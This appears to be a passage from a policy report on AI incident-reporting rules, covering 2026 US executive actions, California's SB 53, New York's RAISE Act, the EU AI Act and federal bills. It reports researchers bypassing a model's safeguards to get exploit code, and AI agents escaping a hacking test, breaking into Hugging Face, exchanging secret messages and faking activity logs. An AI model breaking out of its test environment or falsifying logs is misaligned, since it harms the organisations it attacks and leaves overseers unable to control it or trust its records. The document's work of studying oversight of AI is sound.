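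A study of mine safety has a better comparison group and is directly relevant to the complaint about duplication. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Repeating known facts to a new audience evidently changed how some companies behaved, so the AI reports could have been useful even if they repeated existing information.

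But both laws made information public, while BIS kept its reports confidential. Investors can sell shares in a mining company when they learn it is dangerous, and a factory's neighbors can protest, but nobody outside the government could respond in these ways to what a company told BIS. Mine inspectors could also already fine owners and order miners out of dangerous areas, so the new disclosure rule operated alongside a strong regulator.

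Red-team results are also harder to compare than pollution figures, which anyone can track from year to year. A factory that does badly can improve, while a single release of a sufficiently dangerous model might be irreversible. A 13% fall in mining injuries is a clear success, but if reporting reduced careless AI releases by 13%, most of the risk of a catastrophe would remain.

These studies therefore make it plausible that disclosure alone can change a company's behavior, but confidential disclosure would probably have a smaller effect than they found. They provide little evidence about persuasion by officials or preparation by other agencies, which do not depend on publicity.

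### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer has trained a dangerous model. The developer's report leads to effective action that would not otherwise have happened only if it reveals a danger the company has not already shared, someone understands that danger in time, and someone then acts effectively. The chance of all three is the product of the chance of each, given the ones before it.

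The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works, and are not estimates of what happened in 2024.

| Factor | Sceptic's value | Defender's value | Sceptic's total using the defender's value for this factor | Defender's total using the sceptic's value for this factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report reveals an unshared danger | 10% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Someone understands it in time | 30% | 60% | 0.6% | 6% |
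| Someone acts effectively | 10% | 40% | 1.2% | 3% |
| **All three** | **0.3%** | **12%** | | |

The defender's total is 40 times the sceptic's, although the two never differ by more than a factor of five on any one question. Here they disagree most about duplication, and almost as much about whether anyone can act without a power to halt. A low first value is easiest to justify for OpenAI and Anthropic after August 2024, when both had agreed to government testing, while the defender's value is easier to justify for a developer with no such agreement.

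A power to halt would raise only the last factor. If that factor rose to 80% for both, the sceptic's total would become 2.4% and the defender's 24%. The sceptic's total would rise proportionally more but stay low, because a power to halt is of little use if the reports contain nothing new or nobody understands them in time. Someone who holds both of the sceptics' main objections should therefore want better reports as well as stronger powers.

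The calculation leaves out the incentive effect that Green-Lowe's critic described. If a company fixes a danger to avoid having to report it, the danger never appears in a report. If this happened 5% of the time, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.3% to about 5.3%, so even a weak incentive could matter far more than what officials do with the reports. But the gain would disappear if the duty also led companies to skip tests and so miss an equal share of dangers that they would otherwise have found and fixed.

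Reporting may justify the paperwork even if it has only a small chance of success. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a reportable model would cause a disaster killing a million people. With the sceptic's 0.3% chance of success, the reports would save an average of three lives a year. Most governments would consider that worth the 5,000 hours of work that BIS estimated.

Green-Lowe worried that acting through one party's president would make stronger laws harder to pass. On the sceptic's numbers, a law with a power to halt models would be eight times as effective as the reports alone. Assuming the order and the law were in force for the same length of time, the order would have done more harm than good if it reduced the chance of such a law by more than 12.5 percentage points. On the defender's numbers, the threshold would be 50 points. Another participant doubted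 that the damage would last, arguing that Republicans' opposition to Biden's policies was weak and that advocates had already overcome it in several other areas.

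## Cases from 2026 in which the government learned of dangers without a federal reporting duty

In 2026 US officials learned of several serious AI dangers while no federal law required developers to report them. These cases allow a rough test of the defenders' claims that the reports gave the government valuable situational awareness and an emergency channel. If those claims are right, officials without the reports should have been more easily surprised and should have struggled to act in time. A new model did surprise the White House in April, but in June officials forced another one offline three days after its launch.

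### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic first gave access to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems. These companies reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

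Anthropic had no federal duty to tell the government about the model. Some officials may have known about it before the public did, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions nearly two years of work with the government on testing models before release. If so, the White House was still unprepared. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that the announcement alarmed Washington and that the administration, which had tried to minimize AI regulation, began to support some safety measures.

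The government first responded with meetings and persuasion. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met with technology companies and trade groups. The administration also considered requiring the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments planned to use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House objected when Anthropic proposed extending the preview to another 70 organizations.

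Officials would have learned nothing about Mythos from the 2024 survey, because BIS sent it only once, more than two years earlier. If training the model took more than 10^26 operations, the rule that BIS proposed later in 2024 would have required Anthropic to report a current or planned training run on 15 January 2026 and answer questions about it by 14 February. Those answers would have covered the model's hacking ability only if the company had tested it by then. The next answers would not have been due until 15 May, after the public announcement.

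BIS would therefore probably have known that a large model was coming, but not necessarily why it was alarming. The government's surprise is only weak evidence that revoking the requirement had deprived it of something important.

### The cancelled order and its replacement

The White House planned a more formal response for 21 May and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reconstructed the plan from a leaked draft. Under the plan, developers could have volunteered their most powerful models for government review up to 90 days before release.

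David Sacks, the White House's former senior AI official, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing and let China catch up. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that 90-day reviews would have piled up, because companies had recently released six models within three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that delay was a real drawback but thought it worth accepting. Frazier was not neutral, since he had helped propose a similar review. He and Rozenshtein also warned that without a settled process, a White House facing a serious AI cyberattack would improvise under political pressure and probably overreach.

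Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was that the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. The order set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
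3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, such as infrastructure operators that need to repair their systems.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

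Officials can learn more about a finished model from this process than they could from section 4.2(a), because they can test the model themselves against a common benchmark. They learn less about almost everything else, because developers do not have to take part and the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the think tank IAPS, urges the government to extend the process to biological and other dangers and to models that companies intend to keep for internal use. Biden's reporting requirement had already covered those dangers, and it applied to any model above the threshold, whether or not the developer planned to release it.

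The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified similar gaps. The review could miss dangers if a major developer declined to participate, or if officials defined covered models too narrowly or had too little time. The paper also warned that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers, a risk that the BIS reports had also posed.

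### The suspension of Fable 5

The first emergency came ten days after Trump signed the order, and officials did not use the new process to deal with it. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so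 it disabled the models for everyone.

The Associated Press (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, the kind that had restricted Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. The controls stopped a domestic launch because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest, although export controls had looked like a poor way to do this.

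The legal basis was uncertain. Customers used the models online, so the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and Rozenshtein doubted that remote use counted as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the government normally sends these letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

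The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the bypass could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could write the same demonstration code. If those tests were sound, suspending Fable 5 did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

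Anthropic then trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly regarding foreign nationals' access.

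This case supports only half of the emergency-channel claim. The government had another power it could use within hours, as defenders of the reports had supposed. But the warning came from outside researchers at Amazon, who found the bypass in a model that Anthropic had just released. BIS's proposed rule would not have produced that warning in time, because Anthropic's next notice would have been due on 15 July, two weeks after Fable 5 was back online.

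Regular reports might still have improved the decision. If BIS had already held comparable test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, its staff could have checked whether GPT-5.5 had the same abilities before they suspended Fable 5. The 2024 survey would not have made this easy, since developers did not have to follow a common testing standard. Officials could also have asked the companies specific questions. Section 705 was still in force in June 2026, so the government could have compelled answers even without Biden's order.

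### The dispute over whether the review is voluntary

Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers rather than to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the change. Tech Brew cited a report that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He later wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the same argument from the political left. Conner conceded that no single step had created a licensing system but thought the steps together amounted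 to one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. Conner also thought the rules that Biden's order had placed on companies were small in comparison.

Officials themselves sometimes used the language of licensing. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

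The reply to this argument starts with section 3(c), which NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published before the suspension, describes as a firm rejection of an approval agency for AI. The government's export powers predated the order, so the suspension did not depend on it. The suspension also wasn't a punishment for staying out of government testing, because Anthropic had taken part in that testing since 2024.

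The reply is right about the law, but the critics are largely right about incentives. A company planning a major public launch now has a strong reason to show the model to officials first, because they might otherwise restrict it after release. This threat is much weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself, or for a training run that outsiders don't know about. In 2024, officials could punish a developer for withholding such information from BIS, but they had no comparable penalty under the 2026 review.

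The table shows how the government dealt with four models in the first weeks after the order. It combines information from *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and the companies' statements.

| Model | Government involvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Export controls on 12 June, three days after launch | Back online on 1 July |
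| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same export controls | A set of US organizations regained access after approval on 26 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview before launch | Preview on 26 June and general launch on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Access before release | Google disclosed the arrangement on 21 July |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration for a fixed procedure instead. Anthropic had asked for a transparent process set out in statute, and OpenAI wrote that government control of access should not "become the long-term default".

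The White House finished its framework for the reviews by the August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August it went over the text with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it planned to show the details only to participants, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess what the framework contained. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

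The secrecy continued into the autumn. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then withheld key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the system for letting the NSA's director help set the threshold and then decide which models exceed it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

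Participation depended on pressure as well as invitation. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models. Under the 2024 requirement, BIS could have ordered Meta to answer questions about any model above the threshold.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

The next warning came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking abilities, apparently without being told to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

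The administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release about a week before Hugging Face's announcement. That clearance covered the public product, which has filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI had turned those filters off in the test, and one of the models tested was not available to customers. A review that concentrates on launches can easily miss dangers that arise in such tests.

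OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone about the breach. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably did not qualify, mainly because its connection to a future catastrophe was too indirect.

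Other companies then made similar disclosures. By 4 August Anthropic had confirmed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems three times, according to Forlini. A newsletter post by Millar (2026), *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, reports further disclosures by OpenAI and Google on 16 and 18 September. Google's disclosure covered three intrusions in May, so the public learned of them about four months later, though Google itself may not have discovered them until long after they happened.

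These announcements left out much of what officials would need to judge the danger. For the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They doubted that companies would give detailed answers while reporting remained almost entirely voluntary. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because describing failures attracts more scrutiny than saying little.

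The government had limited means of responding. Executive Order 14409 told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it suits criminals better than a developer whose test went wrong. In October, the government's AI task force declared an obligation to report security incidents but set no penalty for failing to do so.

BIS's proposed rule would have required OpenAI to give notice by 15 July and answers by 14 August, more than three weeks after it publicly acknowledged the breach. Google's answers would have been due the same day, five weeks before it disclosed the May intrusions, so BIS might have learned of them before the public did if Google already knew. The one-week deadline that the Future of Life Institute proposed would have been far more useful in these cases.

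But the rule might have brought out more detail. OpenAI's test measured whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, one of the subjects on which section 4.2(a) explicitly required results. A company might have reported only the scores, but BIS could have asked how the models achieved them and demanded a reply within seven days. It could have put most of Arnold and Llerena's questions to OpenAI in the same way, and a willful refusal to answer would have been a crime. Of the 2026 cases, this one best supports a reporting requirement without a power to halt, because officials mainly needed an explanation.

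### Weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic also told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and passwords secret. The public learned of this in early December 2026, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

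The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

In this case, voluntary disclosure seems to have covered more than the 2024 requirement would have. A weakness in a mathematical method is not obviously one of the software flaws that section 4.2(a) covered, and a company that discovers such a weakness during research may not have conducted a red-team test. BIS could have added a question about cryptography to its questionnaire, but only if it had anticipated the subject.

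A filing might also have gone to the wrong people. The proposed rule would have sent it to BIS, whose surveys had mostly covered defense industries. Staff there would have had to recognize the importance of a technical answer, then arrange to share confidential information with another agency. The NSA, by contrast, employs specialists in making and breaking codes, and it evidently learned enough about the findings to make its request.

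The reported request is a good example of officials trying persuasion after a warning. Its effect is hard to judge, because the companies might have restricted access to their findings anyway. An order to stop the research or keep the results secret would have been legally riskier, given 1990s court rulings on publishing encryption software.

A pause could also have disadvantages. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a foreign laboratory is close to finding the same weakness, the people who maintain the affected systems need to start replacing them soon.

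### Dangers that nobody disclosed

All these cases became known because companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, Hugging Face published the attack on its systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic took their cryptographic findings to the government. The cases can show that voluntary disclosure sometimes works, but not how often it fails, because a comparable danger that a company successfully hid would not be among them.

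The Hugging Face breach comes closest to showing how the government might fail to learn of a danger. OpenAI gave its public account only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. OpenAI may have been preparing to publish anyway, and it may have told officials privately. But if an agent had broken into a smaller organization that never noticed, the developer could easily have stayed silent.

A reporting duty might not have exposed a developer willing to lie. It would have had more effect on the possibly large number of people who might avoid a subject in public but would not lie to a federal agency.

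The companies' cooperation in 2026 may also have depended on the threat of compulsion. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it promised the government earlier access to its models, and OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5. Without such threats, the government might have received less information.

None of these cases involved stolen model weights or an unknown developer with a huge computing cluster, the dangers that the security and hardware reports were best suited to reveal. Perhaps neither danger arose in 2026, but without a duty to report clusters or describe how weights were protected, the government was also less likely to notice them.

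## Later reporting laws and bills

No federal law required AI developers to report dangers in 2026, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) did. It took effect on 1 January, and large developers that ignore it can be fined. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has its own rules for the largest models. These laws are a legacy of Biden's reporting requirement only if his order influenced them. The laws also give some idea of what compulsory reporting produces.

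### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The main ones are:

- **Safety frameworks.** Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. The plan has to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.
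- **Reports on new models.** Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say what part outside evaluators played.
- **Internal use.** Every three months, large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.
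- **Incidents.** All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

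SB 53 makes much more information public than the federal requirement did. Only incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents.

The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them.

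Under SB 53, the hypothetical company whose model helped amateurs with a pathogen would have had to publish more, including a summary of its risk assessment at release, but could still have launched on schedule. It could have withheld details that endangered public safety. Its red-team result would not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the model had not yet harmed anyone.

Unlike section 4.2(a), SB 53 allows a large developer to be fined for breaking its own published framework. A company that had promised to withhold such a model would therefore have broken the law by releasing it. But each company writes its own framework, so the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less.

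### New York's RAISE Act and the European rules

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. No company has yet had to report under it.

New York legislators replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version they passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act omits that ban, as well as the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

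New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to the Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the act. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. This requirement is the closest either state comes to the advance notice BIS wanted. New York would learn who is building frontier models, but not when or where the next training run starts.

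The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so a company planning a large run may have to give notice before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

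| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Notice before a model is finished | No | Identity of large developers only | Yes, once the developer knows it will pass the threshold |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
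| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to halt a model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, including the power to make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. The European system thus combines reporting with a large penalty and a way to stop a release, both of which sceptics thought the American requirement lacked.

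### What came from the 2023 order

Both state laws use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. California's drafters almost certainly took their definition from the order, directly or through an earlier bill. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and the order used exactly the same words. The shared threshold alone would be weak evidence, since two groups of drafters could choose the same round number, but California could also have chosen Europe's lower number or written its own definition.

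State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, a few months after the order. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, as did the first version of the RAISE Act.

The drafters named a different source for the main ideas. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he said the new provisions drew on recommendations from experts Newsom had brought together, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Those experts wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, also traces the law's approach to them and says SB 53 in turn inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

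The order cannot have started California's effort, because Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it. The two state laws also left out much of what was distinctive about section 4.2(a). Neither requires developers to report planned training runs or computing clusters, or sets a lower threshold for biological models. These were among the items companies were least likely to share voluntarily.

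The legislature's reasons for SB 53 resemble the federal ones. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the legislature's reasoning that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". This directly answers the complaint about duplication, although the legislators wrote it eight months after the federal requirement ended and did not base it on the confidential BIS reports.

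The order's clearest contribution was therefore a definition of which models to regulate, which saved later drafters some work and argument. It is much harder to show that New York or California would have passed no law without it, or that companies accepted these laws because BIS had accustomed them to reporting. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 while the federal requirement was in force. By August 2026, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

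### What the reporting laws have produced

California has not published how many reports it has received. On 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any had come through the state's portal. Snow gave no number, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold.

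Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's AI break-ins from voluntary public disclosure, not legally required reports. His office briefed developers on their obligations after the incidents. Seven months after the law took effect, the office was still establishing procedures for responding to an extreme incident, so officials might not have known how to respond even if a company had reported one promptly.

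The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Only one incident category, for models that deceive their developers, does not require actual harm, and it excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

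The exception for evaluations may not have applied, because OpenAI had been testing hacking ability rather than deception. The condition that was harder to meet was that the incident had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Cal OES read the law narrowly, telling Mission Local that legislators had not meant it to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than anything it received under SB 53. Her view supports the sceptics, but voluntary disclosure also had limits. OpenAI allowed the outside investigators to examine only 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

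In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53's rule about companies' own frameworks by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had to publish its framework. It could not have checked the company's conduct against a confidential BIS filing. California has announced no fines under SB 53.

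California's most serious action relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can be based on violations of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case.

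Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If OpenAI had not noticed the incident before then, even a very short reporting deadline would not have produced an early warning.

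Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take any profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

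The suit resembles the federal government's use of export controls against Anthropic. In both cases, officials learned of a danger without a mandatory report, then used a law not written for AI safety. A court order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 cannot do.

Fines have therefore not produced a visible flow of incident reports. The best results so far are the documents that developers must publish. Cal OES's first annual summary should show whether companies have also been reporting incidents privately. If it lists none, readers might not be able to tell whether none occurred, companies failed to report them, or the definition excluded them.

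### California's proposed shutdown power

The 2026 incidents led California to reconsider a law that depends on reporting. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut down a model, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener now believes the bill would have covered the OpenAI breach. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

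On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

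Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would widen the definition of reportable incidents and cut the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If the July breach qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it, SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 31 July to report it, ten days after OpenAI told the public. New York's deadline would have been 19 July, and the proposed one 18 July.

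These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

This history partly supports the idea that reporting laws make stronger laws easier to pass. SB 53 gave California an agency, a portal and a set of definitions to amend. But the evidence that persuaded officials came from voluntary disclosures about incidents that the law did not cover.

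### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has also moved toward giving the government both information and the power to intervene. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a company must do before releasing a model.

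The FRONTIER Act is mainly a reporting bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's later revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

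The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws and finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore have had a better chance of qualifying as one. But the draft omitted the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

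Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Biden's 2023 executive order included no such licensing requirement, although Republicans accused him of introducing one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, relies more on direct observation than on filings or prior approval. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice problems that no questionnaire covered. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

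None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one, a future president could not end it by executive order, the way Trump ended Biden's requirement.

### Whether the order made legislation harder

Green-Lowe, the former advocate who doubted the order's value, thought that Biden had made stronger laws harder to pass by acting without Congress, which tied the issue to one party. Later events give this argument some support. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they called "dangerous", and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Regular reporting ended before Congress had seriously considered whether it was useful.

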